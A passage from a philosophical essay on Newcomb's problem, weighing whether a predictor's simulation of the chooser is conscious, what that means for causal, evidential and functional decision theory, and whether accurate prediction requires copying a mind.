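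A supporter can reply that Schwarz considers only the people who were born. Under a rule against having children, most of them would never have existed, which by their own standards is worse than the misery some of them would have been spared. Schwarz can answer that you already exist, and that nothing you decide now can change that.

Your father is as conscious as you are, but you know that you are not him, so this case relies only on dependence. Becoming more or less certain that simulations are conscious would not change it. The same is true of the blackmail case if the blackmailer judges people by their reputations rather than by simulating them.

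Schwarz thinks we can explain the appeal of cooperating with a twin without a new decision theory. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, a woman called Twinky and her clone each get five years in prison if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Suppose Twinky cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, and so tries to minimise the total number of years they serve:

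| | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twinky stays silent | 2 years | 10 years |
| Twinky confesses | 10 years | 10 years |

Silence is never worse and is sometimes much better, so even a follower of CDT can stay silent. Likewise, someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission can refuse a blackmailer. Schwarz thinks evolution could have given us such motives, and that a follower of CDT who cares about others would do well in a world like ours, though she would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

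Consciousness matters in his alternative, though it did not in functional decision theory. Twinky would understandably care about a clone who suffers in prison. If the clone is a zombie, she has much less reason to care how long its sentence is, and without that concern CDT tells her to confess.

### Whether two things run the same process

MacAskill also doubts that there is a fact about whether the predictor has run your decision process. Imagine a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If people there read minus signs as we do, the calculator gives the negative of every correct answer, but if they read them the other way round, it does the same sums as ours. The machine is physically identical in both cases, so MacAskill concludes that whether two things run the same process depends on how we interpret them. Functional decision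 theory would then recommend one box under one interpretation of the predictor's simulation and two boxes under another.

A commenter replies that the problem determines which interpretation to use. If your simulation gives its answer in French, "deux boîtes" counts as two-boxing because the predictor leaves the box empty when it hears those words. This reply seems right for a simulation whose output the predictor uses directly. It helps less when the predictor uses a method quite unlike yours and you have to decide whether that method contains your reasoning.

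Demski answers that functionalists, who explain the mind in terms of computation, also need a fact about which process a computer is running, because without one nothing settles whether the computer is conscious. Neal therefore can't use this objection against the policy view without undermining his own argument that the simulation is conscious. More generally, you can't use it if you are certain that a simulation is conscious because of the process it runs, but you can if you are certain that simulations feel nothing, or if the copy is a human twin whose consciousness you attribute to her biology.

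MacAskill has a related worry that small changes in the set-up can abruptly change what functional decision theory recommends. Suppose a physical condition, like the lesion that makes people love smoking, inclines people to take one box and also causes the opaque box to be full. The theory recommends taking both boxes, because the condition contains no model of your reasoning. Now suppose instead that an agent examines you for the condition and fills the box if you have it, and that this agent gradually becomes more sophisticated. At some point the agent counts as a predictor and the theory suddenly recommends taking one box, which MacAskill finds implausible.

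Commenters point out that the best choice often changes suddenly. If one hotel slowly raises its prices, at some point you should switch to another. But the two hotels are equally good at that point, so choosing the wrong one would cost you almost nothing, whereas in MacAskill's example an imperceptible change in the agent could change the value of one-boxing by hundreds of thousands of dollars. Supporters could avoid this by letting dependence come in degrees. Neal faces a similar difficulty if a simulation becomes conscious at some precise point as it gets more detailed, and he could avoid it by being unsure where that point lies.

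### Not knowing who is simulating you

In Neal's argument, if you are a simulation, the predictor in the story is running you and will fill the real boxes according to the rule you have been told. But someone else might be running you for another reason, and that simulation could look exactly the same from the inside. The reader mentioned earlier, whose predictor rewards people for taking both transparent boxes, asks why you should assume you are in the more convenient simulation.

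Let a be your credence that you are a simulation whose one-boxing will put the million in the real box, b your credence that you are one whose one-boxing will keep it out, and r your credence that you are real and facing the ordinary predictor. A follower of CDT should take one box whenever

(a − b) × $1,000,000 > r × $1,000.

If r is 1/2, a has to exceed b by only 0.0005. Simulators who pay nobody still don't affect the comparison. To defeat the argument, a critic therefore has to show that the two kinds of simulation have almost exactly the same probability, or that the opposite kind is more likely. Pointing out that you can't be sure who is simulating you isn't enough.

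Predictors need to be accurate, which gives you some reason to think that a is larger. To predict what a real participant will do, a predictor has to show the simulation what the participant will see. If the opposite predictor's real participants know its rule, its simulations will hear that rule too, whereas you have heard the ordinary one. The reader's predictor is more unusual, because it simulates you in one puzzle to decide what to pay you in another. You can't work out how common such predictors are from the definition of Newcomb's problem, because that is an empirical question.

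You could instead trust the description you were given, which mentions only the ordinary predictor. A critic will ask why you trust that part but not the part about the boxes already being full or empty. A defender can answer that the ordinary predictor has a reason to mislead its simulation about the timing, since the simulation has to think as the real participant will, but no such reason to hide its rule. This is a fair answer, but it makes the case for one-boxing depend on a guess about the simulator's motives.

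Taking Left in Bomb makes sense under CDT only if you are almost certainly a simulation run by a predictor who does what her note describes. Even a small chance that you are real and she follows some other rule could outweigh the $100, because taking Left could then kill you.

If copies certainly feel nothing and you can tell that you feel something, you are not in a simulation, and under CDT you can ignore all the simulations. Under the policy view, you still have to consider which predictors respond to your choice, as with the second predictor in counterfactual mugging. If copies are certainly conscious, the objection applies in full.

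### Whether the puzzle makes sense

Some philosophers deny that anyone could face Newcomb's problem. In *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation* (1977), Mackie concludes, in a passage Neal quotes, that no conceivable situation satisfies everything we would naturally take the story to require. Mackie also thinks it is pointless to ask what you should do if your character has already determined your choice.

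A conscious simulation wouldn't answer Mackie's objection, because you might be the simulation and so wouldn't know that your choice came after the prediction. An unconscious simulation might answer it, if such a simulation were possible and you knew you weren't it.

José Luis Bermúdez argues in "Does Newcomb's Problem Actually Exist?" (in Ahmed's collection *Newcomb's Problem*, 2018) that an ideally rational agent could never face a Newcomb problem. He challenges anyone who disagrees to describe a case in full and explain how a rational person could come to have the probabilities it requires.

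Neal answers the challenge with cases that someone could run today. In one, which he calls an impersonal Newcomb problem, the organisers use a sample to estimate what most people in a city would do, and fill the opaque box accordingly. Suppose you know that 80% of adults in Toronto make the same choice, but not which choice it is. If you consider yourself a typical Torontonian, you should be 80% confident that your choice matches the majority's. Under EDT, one-boxing is then worth $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000, but under CDT you should still take both boxes. The case involves no copy of you, so the result can't depend on whether a copy is conscious.

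This seems to answer Bermúdez where ordinary people are concerned. It may not answer his claim about ideal agents, because Neal's argument depends on a population in which people disagree, and Neal accepts that perfectly rational participants would all make the same choice.

Schwarz suggests another feasible set-up in *Realistic Newcomb Problems*. If there were a drug that temporarily stopped people forming memories, an experimenter could run the game on two successive days and use your choice on the first day to fill the boxes on the second. The experimenter wouldn't even need the drug, as long as you were reasonably confident that this had happened. Schwarz thinks that in the right circumstances many people would be more than 80% confident.

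In the version with the drug, the "copy" is you on the previous day, so it is certainly conscious. If the experimenter tells you the same thing on both days, you can't know which day it is. If real money is at stake only on the second day, a follower of CDT who gives each day a credence of 1/2 and cares about her winnings should take one box, by the same arithmetic as in Neal's simulation. A critic could again object that the puzzle has changed, but could hardly call it impossible.

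Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, objects to the search for realistic versions. He thinks the link between your choice and the prediction is meant to be inexplicable, so that explaining it by a common cause replaces the puzzle with an easier one. In his view, no choice is the right one, because the puzzle conceals a paradox of self-reference. The predictor works like a mirror, and you are playing a prisoner's dilemma against yourself. Slezak sets out the paradox in three steps:

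1. I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts.
2. The demon predicts whatever I choose.
3. So I choose the opposite of whatever I choose.

This resembles the liar paradox, "This sentence is false." The argument is valid, but Newcomb's problem doesn't include the first step. Someone who takes both boxes may wish the predictor had expected her to take one, but she doesn't plan to do the opposite of whatever it expected. If it foresaw two-boxing, she still takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000, without contradiction. Slezak's demon is also right only 95% of the time, so even someone determined to defy it might be among the 5% it gets wrong.

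His paradox is closer to the version with two transparent boxes. Neal points out that if a participant would take both boxes when she sees the million and only one when she sees that the second box is empty, no prediction about her can be correct. She always does the opposite of what the predictor expects, whether it runs a conscious simulation of her, runs a zombie simulation or reads her diary.

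## Whether your own experience shows that you are not the copy

If the predictor's simulation of you is conscious, you might be the simulation, and a follower of CDT then has a reason to take one box. If the simulation is a zombie, she seems to lose that reason, because she can argue as follows:

1. I am conscious.
2. The simulation is not.
3. Therefore I am not the simulation.

In his footnote about zombies, Neal relies on the inference that you are not the simulation because you are conscious and it is not, but he doesn't defend it. The inference is valid, and anyone who calls the simulation a zombie already accepts that it is not conscious. The doubts are about how you know that you are conscious, given that the simulation would claim to know the same about itself, and about how much this knowledge helps you choose.

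The inference also requires you to know that its second step is true. The philosopher Teruji Thomas, writing about whether we live in a simulation, notes that your evidence could make it likely that we do even if conscious simulations are impossible, as long as you don't know that they are. Similarly, someone who is unsure whether the predictor's simulation is conscious can't rule out being the simulation just by noticing that she is conscious. To consider the inference at its strongest, suppose you are certain that the simulation feels nothing.

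### Evidence that only one of you has

Suppose the coin lands heads, so the researchers leave Sleeping Beauty asleep on Tuesday, and she mumbles in her sleep, "I'm awake, so either the coin landed tails or today isn't Tuesday." She is wrong, if she means anything at all, but this hardly gives her a reason to doubt that she is awake when she is. You might think the zombie case is similar, and that you may be able to tell you have experience even though the zombie can't tell it lacks it.

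The philosopher Brian Weatherson defends a bolder version of this idea in *Are You a Sim?* (2003), a reply to Bostrom's argument that if most minds like ours are simulated, you should think that yours probably is too. Weatherson calls a simulated person a Sim only if she is conscious, so a human and a Sim may have exactly the same experiences, but he argues that they may still have different evidence.

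On one view, which Weatherson takes from Timothy Williamson, your evidence includes the things you see, so someone who sees a dagger has different evidence from a Sim who "sim-sees" a simulated one. On another, which he takes from W. V. O. Quine, your evidence consists of what happens at your sense organs. A Sim has no eyes, so if your evidence includes the fact that light is irritating your eyes, you should be certain that you are human. The Sim may not know that her evidence differs from yours, but as Weatherson points out, this would show that the evidence is the same only if people always knew exactly what their evidence was, which he finds implausible.

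You can distinguish yourself from a zombie without either of these views, because you have experiences and it has none. But if either view is right, it also undermines Neal's argument about conscious simulations. A real participant's evidence would include the real boxes in front of her, so she could be certain that she was real however vivid the simulation's experiences were. Under CDT, she should then take both boxes whether or not the simulation was conscious.

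Weatherson himself concludes only that someone who knows that most minds like hers are Sims may still be very confident that she is human without being irrational. He doesn't say that she must be that confident. In Newcomb's problem with the usual sums of money, a follower of CDT should take both boxes only if she is more than 99.9% confident that she is real. If the evidence permits that much confidence but doesn't require it, then, oddly, two followers of CDT could have the same evidence, make opposite choices, and both be rational.

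He also argues against setting your confidence by counting. Suppose more than 90% of minds like ours belong to Sims, and that last night you stubbed your toe in circumstances so peculiar that almost nobody else has had the same experience. Call someone a "suman" if she is a human who has had that experience or a Sim who has not. Since hardly anyone has had it, nearly every Sim is a suman, and more than 85% of all these minds are sumans. If you set your confidence by counting, you would be 90% sure that you are a Sim and 85% sure that you are a suman, and therefore at least 75% sure that you are both. But a Sim who is a suman never stubbed her toe like that, so you would have to be at least 75% confident that something you clearly remember never happened to you.

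This argument is less effective against Neal, who counts only you and a simulation of you. The simulation also remembers the stubbed toe, so you can give each candidate a probability of 1/2 without doubting your memory. The philosopher Adam Elga defends a principle of this narrower kind, which divides your confidence evenly among people whose situations feel the same. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects to that principle too, partly because of Elga's concept of evidence.

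Neal's simulation is harder to dismiss than traditional sceptical arguments about brains in vats. A sceptic about the external world offers no evidence that there are any brains in vats, but Neal's participant has good evidence that somebody has simulated her. She can ignore the sceptic and still wonder whether she is the simulation. *The simulation argument* (Bostrom 2005), a reply to Weatherson, discusses how Bostrom's own argument also differs from the traditional ones.

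### How you might know that you are not a zombie

Weatherson's views about evidence leave it unclear how you know that you have experiences. The philosopher David Chalmers tries to explain this in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief* (2003). He assumes that facts about experience can't be defined in terms of physical facts or what the brain does. His main example is Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has only seen black, white and grey.

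When Mary first sees a tomato, she can attend to her experience of red and think, "This experience is like *this*." Chalmers argues that the experience is then part of what her thought means. He pictures the thought as having a slot that the experience fills. Such a thought can't be false, because the experience she is describing also supplies the description. He thinks it is also justified by what he calls acquaintance, a direct relation you have to your experiences simply by having them.

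Mary's zombie twin goes through the same process as Mary, but she has no experience to give her thought its content. Chalmers says her thought is either false or empty, and he leans towards empty. So although she says the same words as Mary, she doesn't have the same belief.

Sydney Shoemaker argues that if zombies are possible, they form the same beliefs about their experiences as we do, by the same mechanisms. He concludes that since their beliefs would be false and unjustified, ours must be unjustified too. Chalmers replies that the beliefs are not the same. He thinks this reply works even under epiphenomenalism, the view that experience has no effects on the physical world, which he takes seriously but does not endorse. His reason is that an experience that is part of a belief is more closely connected to it than a cause would be.

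Few of your beliefs about your own mind are protected from error in this way. Someone who expects a burn may briefly mistake a cold sensation for a hot one, and Chalmers accepts that ordinary beliefs such as "I am in pain" can be wrong. To reach "I am conscious", he starts with the thought that this experience is like *this*, infers that it is an experience, and adds that if it exists, he is the one having it. He admits that the last step raises old problems about the self that he can't solve.

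In the case of the boxes, that step is hard to doubt if "I" refers to the person sitting in the room. Under the policy view, though, you choose as a process that runs both in the room and in the predictor's computer. The experience then shows that the process is running in the room, but not that it is running only there.

### The same words from the same causes

Yudkowsky argues against epiphenomenalism in an essay on the website Read the Sequences. He imagines a philosopher typing a paper about consciousness while her zombie twin, identical to her atom for atom, types the same paper. You can trace each keystroke back through her muscles and nerves to the inner monologue in her brain. Every cause you find in the philosopher is also present in the twin, so whatever explains why the twin writes about consciousness also explains why the philosopher does.

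Chalmers had accepted this in his 1996 book *The Conscious Mind*. He added that his belief was still justified because he had the experience, even if his brain alone had no justification. Yudkowsky replies that something typed that sentence too, and that on Chalmers's account it must have been a purely physical "outer Chalmers" who writes about consciousness for no good reason and happens to be right. He compares this to an artificial intelligence that can rewrite itself and finds that one of its parts keeps writing falsehoods to its memory. It should treat that part as a bug and remove it. If epiphenomenalism were true, an artificial intelligence that inspected the part of itself that writes "I am conscious" would find nothing that made the statement more likely to be true.

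By 2003 Chalmers thought that his earlier discussion was "at best suboptimal", and his idea that experiences form part of our beliefs about them partly replaces it. This lets him better explain how Mary knows that she is not the zombie, because if her experience is part of her belief, the belief isn't true by luck. But a predictor only needs to know which boxes she will take, and no experience is part of her hand's movement towards them or of the sentence she types. If epiphenomenalism is true, her hand would have moved in the same way without the experience.

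### Three rules

Suppose a predictor with a nearly perfect record runs an unconscious simulation of everyone who plays. You might follow one of three rules: take one box, take both, or take one box unless you are conscious. The third seems to pay the most. Because your simulation is unconscious, it should take one box, and the predictor will put the million in the opaque box. You are conscious, so you can then take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000.

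| Your rule | What the simulation does | The opaque box | What you do | You leave with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take one box | Takes one | Full | Take one | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Takes both | Empty | Take both | $1,000 |
| Take one box unless you are conscious | Reports that it is conscious and takes both | Empty | Take both | $1,000 |

The third rule fails because the simulation follows it too. The simulation goes through the same steps as you and wrongly concludes that it is conscious, but the predictor still fills the box according to what the simulation does. In practice, following the third rule is the same as always taking both boxes.

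The rule would work only if the simulation could tell that it was unconscious. Let e be the probability that it says so and takes one box. The third rule is then worth

$1,000 + e × $1,000,000,

which is more than the $1,000,000 from always taking one box only if e is above 0.999. The predictor would then be wrong about nearly everyone who followed the rule.

A defender of CDT will recognise this as the old complaint that two-boxers end up poorer. They will give the usual reply that the predictor had already left your opaque box empty, so taking only that box would have got you nothing.

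Neal gives a similar reply on behalf of smokers in the lesion case. If someone asks a smoker, "If you're so smart, why are ya dying?", she can answer that she has the lesion through no fault of her own. He is less sure about a version in which the lesion changes the rule people use to make decisions. The smoker can still blame the lesion, but it is less clear that a healthy non-smoker could have done better by smoking, since reasoning her way to smoking would have taken unusual effort.

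The same doubt applies to someone who takes one box after an accurate simulation. Her opaque box is full because her way of reasoning leads to one-boxing. To collect the extra $1,000, she would have to depart from the reasoning the predictor just simulated. This gives another reason to doubt Neal's comparison between a zombie simulation and a statistical prediction, though it doesn't refute CDT, whose defenders can say that she was free to depart from that reasoning and should have. In Neal's Toronto example, everyone faces an opaque box with the same contents, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. When the predictor simulates each participant separately, each person's reasoning affects the prediction about her, and two-boxers nearly always leave with less.

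So the third rule's poor result doesn't show that you are wrong to believe you are conscious. The belief may be true and well justified even though acting on it is associated with an empty box. In Fallenstein's puzzle, too, you may keep reasoning "I think, therefore I am" while choosing as if you might not exist.

If you fully accept the inference, you face the original problem again, in which CDT disagrees with EDT and the policy view. You can no longer argue that you might be the simulation, which matters if you follow CDT and had no other reason to take one box. The inference doesn't affect the argument that the same reasoning produces both your choice and the simulation's.

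### What consciousness does

Anyone who uses the inference also has to say whether being conscious makes any difference to what you choose, and either answer causes trouble.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Descartes thought that human bodies would not behave in characteristically human ways without minds. If he was right and experience affects behavior, a simulation that left out experience and put nothing in its place should predict your choices badly, at least when they depended on how something felt. A nearly perfect record would then be evidence that the predictor's simulations were conscious, and you would have less reason to accept the second step of the inference.

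Now suppose that being conscious makes no difference to what you do. An unconscious simulation could then predict you perfectly, but you would call yourself conscious whether or not you were. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with aliens who leave you a black box. It does nothing when you prod it, but it must have some effects, because you can see it and feel its weight. They leave a second box in your living room that has no effects, so you have no idea it is there. If consciousness were like the second box, it would be hard to see how you came to be talking about it.

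Chalmers can reply that you don't need to detect your experience through its effects, because it is part of your belief. This seems to be an epiphenomenalist's best answer, but it depends on Chalmers's assumption that facts about experience can't be reduced to facts about what the brain does. A functionalist can reject that assumption and say that a simulation detailed enough to predict you perfectly is conscious, which would make the second step of the inference false.

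A position between these two answers is also possible. Perhaps experience affects your choices, and some unconscious part of the program does the same job in the simulation. The simulation could differ from you in this way because, unlike Yudkowsky's zombie, it is not an exact physical duplicate. A thermometer may read 15 degrees because of the warmth of the air, while a program elsewhere calculates the same reading without being warmed by anything. The program doesn't make the thermometer less reliable. In the same way, your experience could cause you to say that you are conscious, and the simulation could say so for a different reason.

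This seems the most defensible position for someone who thinks the simulation predicts well but feels nothing. It makes your belief reliable without making the simulation inaccurate. But you can't confirm that you are the thermometer by checking your reading, because the program would give the same reading. You have to rely on something like Chalmers's notion of acquaintance, or assume that your awareness of your own experience works as it seems to.

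With the usual sums of money, a follower of CDT would take one box if they had even a 1% doubt about whether their own experience shows that they are not the copy. A 1% chance that the simulation is conscious would have the same effect.

The philosopher Tim Bayne objected that acquaintance makes you certain only if you are attentive and not confused, and that you can't be certain you meet these conditions. Chalmers replies that this would show at most that you can't rule out being uncertain, not that, given what you know, you might be having no experience. If he is right, doubts about his theory don't give you a reason to assign a probability to being a zombie. But his reply is most convincing for thoughts such as "this experience is like *this*", and a participant deciding how many boxes to take needs a longer chain of reasoning to reach "I am not the simulation".

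### A computer in another room

Even if the inference is sound, it may seem absurd that how many boxes you should take depends on whether a computer elsewhere has experiences. You can't observe its experiences, you may not care about them, and the money would be the same without them.

A defender of causal decision theory can answer that whether the simulation is conscious determines which causal role you might be playing. If it is conscious, you might be the simulation, whose choice decides whether the opaque box is filled. If it isn't, you can only be the person who takes the boxes away.

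This is easy to understand in a simpler case. Imagine two identical rooms, each with a lever. Pulling the lever in the first room adds $1,000 to a bank account, and pulling the one in the second removes $1,000,000 from the same account. If there is a person in each room and you don't know which room you are in, you should leave the lever alone. If you learn that the second room contains only a mechanical arm, you know you are in the first room and should pull. The fact about the second room changes what you should do because you can infer from it which lever you are holding.

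But the arm in this story moves independently of you. Suppose instead that an engineer modelled your reasoning an hour ago and programmed the arm to pull its lever if you would pull yours. The arm feels nothing and has already moved, and you still know that you are in the first room. Under CDT, you should pull, because that adds $1,000 to the account. But if the model is accurate, anyone who pulls finds $999,000 less in the account, and anyone who doesn't finds the balance unchanged. The defender has explained why a copy's experiences can matter to who you might be, but CDT and its rivals disagree about whether those experiences should matter to what you do when the copy's choice will match yours with or without them.

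The disagreement is starker if you can buy information about the simulation. Suppose a follower of CDT thinks there is a 50% chance that the simulation is conscious. She reasons as a halfer, so she is 1/4 confident of being the simulation and would take one box. After the predictor has filled the boxes, a trustworthy expert offers to tell her, for $100, whether the simulation is conscious. If it isn't, she can safely take both boxes and gain $1,000. The answer is therefore worth $500 to her on average, so she buys it.

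The simulation received the same offer and heard the same answer. If the answer is no, the simulation has already taken both boxes, so the opaque one is empty and she leaves with $900. If nobody had made the offer, she and the simulation would both have taken one box, and she would have left with $1,000,000. A follower of EDT or the policy view would still take one box even after hearing the expert's answer for free.

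## Whether an accurate prediction must create a conscious copy

The argument that you might be the predictor's simulation assumes that the predictor runs one. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is nearly always right, but its method is unspecified. Supporters of the argument therefore claim that a predictor this accurate would have to use a simulation.

David Lewis, who wanted a predictor to build a replica of him, seems to have taken something like this for granted. In a passage that Neal quotes, he called simulation the "potentially predictive process par excellence". Perhaps he never asked whether he was the replica because he didn't think a replica had to be very accurate, and a person could tell himself apart from a poor one. In the same paper, he treated each prisoner in a prisoner's dilemma as a simulation of the other, and an average reliability just above 0.5005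 was enough for his purposes.

### "You-complete" problems

Aaronson thinks that anyone who could reliably predict how many boxes you will take could predict everything else about you. He therefore calls this prediction problem "you-complete", by analogy with computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and solving it would let you solve every other problem in the class.

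He imagines a chooser whose decision depends on a passing thought. The chooser remembers Andrew, a counsellor at Camp Kirkville who once told him off for hiding candy bars under the bed. He counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. A predictor that didn't know about the candy bars could only have guessed the choice.

A commenter called Wolfgang objected that the predictor only has to forecast which box you will pick, not your inner feelings, so it may need to model only a small part of your brain. The forecast is a single bit of information about a single situation. Aaronson replied that this bit could depend on any of your feelings or memories. He compared the task to the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop. If you could solve that problem, you could also work out whether a program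 would ever enter some particular state.

But the comparison also supports Wolfgang's view. No method solves the halting problem for every program, yet many individual programs are easy. For example, a program that just prints "one box" and then ends will obviously halt. A predictor would need to be able to simulate all of you if it had to handle every way you might make up your mind. But to predict the choice you will actually make, it needs only what that choice depends on, which may be one short argument.

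Another commenter, Cheshire Cat, doubted that people can base a choice on every aspect of their experience, since their computing power is limited. In reply, Aaronson weakened his own claim a little. He wrote that the predictor needs only enough power to predict your choice and anything else that might affect it, and that it has to create another instance of you "at least at the specific moment when you're making the choice".

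Aaronson made a larger concession in *PHYS771 Lecture 18*. When a student suggested that a limited set of data would let you predict people very well most of the time, he said that this was probably true. He had once written a simple program that guessed which letter people would type next when they could type two letters in any order they liked. It was right about 70% of the time, and he couldn't beat it even though he knew how it worked. One student, who said he "just used his free will", held it to exactly 50%.

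Wolfgang also noticed that the argument could undermine itself. If Aaronson's solution became famous and everyone accepted it, the predictor could just check that you had heard of it instead of simulating you, and you would lose the reason the solution gave you for taking one box. Some people would notice this and switch to two boxes, and others would foresee the switch and reconsider. Once people differed in how far they followed this reasoning, they would be hard to predict, and the predictor might need to simulate them after all.

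### Prediction by category

Neal shows in detail how a predictor could do without copies. It sorts people into categories and finds out how the people in each category tend to choose. Suppose there are two categories, and 1,000 potential participants would divide as follows:

| | Would take one box | Would take both boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group A (800 people) | 40 | 760 |
| Group B (200 people) | 110 | 90 |

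The obvious rule is to predict two-boxing for everyone in group A and one-boxing for everyone in group B. That gets 110 of the 150 one-boxers right (73%) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89%). Neal wants the predictor to be equally accurate for both, so he has it pick about 14% of group A at random and predict one-boxing for them as well. Its predictions are then correct for about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. For a follower of EDT who doesn't know which group she is in, one-boxing is worth $770,000 and two-boxing $231,000. If she knew the rule and that she was in group B, she would learn nothing more from her choice, as with the philosophy student, and she would take both boxes.

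The hard part is finding out how each group behaves. The predictor can't rely on asking people, because they often answer hypothetical questions differently from how they would act. It would have to convince a sample of people that they were playing the real game before it could predict anyone, perhaps by bribing others to pose as satisfied past participants. People's choices might also depend on the accuracy it advertised, so it would have to keep adjusting that figure until it matched the accuracy it achieved. Neal admits that there may be no such figure above 0.5005, but he thinks there very likely is one.

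An experiment he discusses gives some support to this. In 1992, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a program from MIT had studied their answers to several dozen earlier questions and predicted what they would do in a Newcomb problem. There was no such program, and 65% of the participants took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. The rule would probably do less well with new people, because Shafir and Tversky chose it after seeing how these 40 behaved. Only about a dollar was at stake, too. Still, the rule's accuracy was far above 0.5005, and the rule was clearly not a copy of anyone.

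Neal expects a predictor to do better with more categories. Twenty yes-or-no attributes would produce more than a million categories, and studying them separately would require hundreds of millions of participants. If the predictor could assume that the attributes affect one another only in pairs, it would need to estimate only 231 numbers.

Neal thinks a predictor can't reach an accuracy of 0.9999 by looking up how people like you behave. It would need details of your brain, perhaps down to the strengths of individual synapses, and at that level you differ greatly from everyone it has studied before. It would therefore have to know how brains work and calculate what yours was going to do, which he thinks means simulating your thoughts.

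### How much accuracy shows

The strength of this argument depends on how many people are hard to predict. Suppose a predictor without simulations is always right about people who have settled views and right half the time about people who might go either way. If a fraction f of participants might go either way, its accuracy is 1 − f/2. An accuracy of 0.9999 requires f to be at most 1 in 5,000. That seems far too low for a puzzle meant to make people think, so Neal is probably right about a predictor this good.

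A perfect record over a few hundred games is weak evidence that a predictor simulates anybody. Aaronson's predictor has played hundreds of games without a mistake, but a predictor with an accuracy of only 99% would get through 300 games without a mistake about one time in twenty. At that accuracy, as many as 1 participant in 50 could be unpredictable.

A sensible predictor might also use both methods, scanning people with settled views and simulating only the rest. How likely you were to be a simulation would then depend on how you made up your mind. Someone who was deciding by counting the letters in a camp counsellor's name would have good reason to suspect that she was a simulation, while someone who had taken both boxes in every discussion of the puzzle for thirty years would have very little.

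Low accuracy doesn't rule out a copy either. Neal mentions a predictor whose simulation is excellent but whose careless assistant sometimes fills the boxes wrongly. If the assistant gets it wrong three times in ten, the predictor is right only about 70% of the time, which makes it less accurate than the predictor with two categories. Yet a simulated participant who takes one box raises the chance that the million is there from 30% to 70%, which is worth $400,000 to the real participant. A follower of CDT who might be the simulation should therefore take one box here, but both boxes against the more accurate predictor that uses categories.

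### Predicting people without creating them

Some models fall between a table of categories and a full simulation, working through some of your reasoning and leaving out the rest. It is hard to say when such a model would be conscious. Yudkowsky's essay *Nonperson Predicates* treats this as a problem in designing artificial intelligence. A system that models the world may form models of people that are themselves people, though "not necessarily the same person", and discarding them may be terrible.

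Yudkowsky's wiki entry *Nonperson predicate* proposes a test that returns either "Don't know" or "Definitely not a person". The test may return "Don't know" for any number of programs that are not people, but it must never return "Definitely not a person" for a program that is a person. A designer could combine several such tests and run any model that at least one of them cleared. Nobody would need a full theory of consciousness to do this, only a way to recognise some programs that clearly lack it. A table of how two groups of people choose would presumably pass immediately, while a simulation detailed enough to include your memories of summer camp might never pass.

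Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs only models that have passed a test meant to rule out consciousness. A follower of CDT would take both boxes only if she trusted the test a great deal. With the usual sums, a halfer would have to be more than 99.8% sure that the model feels nothing, so a test that wrongly cleared one model in a hundred wouldn't persuade her to take both boxes.

A rough model of you might be conscious without being "the same person". It might lack most of your memories, or find itself in a room with no detail. You could then tell that you were not that model, and you would have no reason to think that your choice was the one that determined what went in the boxes. Someone who wanted to avoid harming the models would still have to worry about this one.

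### What physics allows

In a world governed by classical physics, a predictor could in principle measure the position and velocity of every molecule in your body and calculate what you would do. Quantum mechanics rules this out. According to the no-cloning theorem, no process can duplicate an unknown quantum state, so Neal concludes that a perfect simulation of a person is impossible even in principle. Physicists can transfer an unknown state, but only by destroying the original.

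One of the commenters on Aaronson's post thought that quantum randomness was the obstacle, because an exact copy of Aaronson would make different choices from the original. Aaronson answered that the predictor needs to know only how likely you are to make each choice. If you take one box with probability p, it can put the million in the opaque box with the same probability. You then expect

p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,

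which is highest when you are certain to take one box. Randomness leaves the puzzle much as it was. The no-cloning theorem is a more serious obstacle because it limits what the predictor can find out about you.

Whether that limit matters depends on how brains work. A predictor could perhaps measure what it needs without disturbing you if your choices depend only on fairly coarse features, such as the strengths of the connections between neurons, but not if they sometimes depend on microscopic events. Aaronson and Neal both treat this as an open scientific question. If minds could be copied, this would raise awkward puzzles about which copy is you, but in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* Aaronson warns against taking the awkwardness as evidence that minds can't be copied.

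Neal's guess, which he calls only somewhat informed, is that someone could in principle create a conscious being very like you. But he thinks that for some people this being would have a significant chance of choosing differently from the original, because a decision can depend on which memory comes to mind or on the exact timing of a reaction. If he is right, the usual near-perfect predictor might be physically impossible, but you might still face a less accurate one whose simulation of you was conscious and wondering which of you was real. The causal argument for taking one box would still hold, because the gain that Neal calculates for a follower of CDT doesn't depend on how often you and the simulation choose alike.

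### Counting identical runs

These difficulties disappear if the participant is a program, because a digital computer's contents can be copied exactly. If the program deliberates in an artificial room with no input from outside, the predictor can run a copy of both on a faster machine and be certain of the result. Neal doesn't count this as the standard problem, which is about how human beings should choose, and he isn't sure that the same choice would be right for a program.

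He is unsure whether two identical runs produce two conscious beings or one. If they produce two, he asks whether a computer that performs every operation twice to catch hardware errors also produces two. If they produce one, he asks whether there would be two if a few colours in one of the rooms were changed so slightly that there was only a tiny chance of different behaviour. He also asks whether the answer matters for anything.

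Whether two identical runs produce one being or two doesn't affect what a follower of CDT should do, given the usual sums of money. If there are two beings, she has an even chance of being the one in the predictor's machine, and she gains $499,500 on average by taking one box instead of two. If there is one being running on both machines, her choice determines both what goes into the opaque box and how many boxes she takes. She then gets $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,000 by taking two, a difference of $999,000. Neal argues that a participant and her simulations must be separate people, but his argument doesn't show that there are two beings here, because it relies on them tossing coins that can land differently, and identical runs have no such coins.

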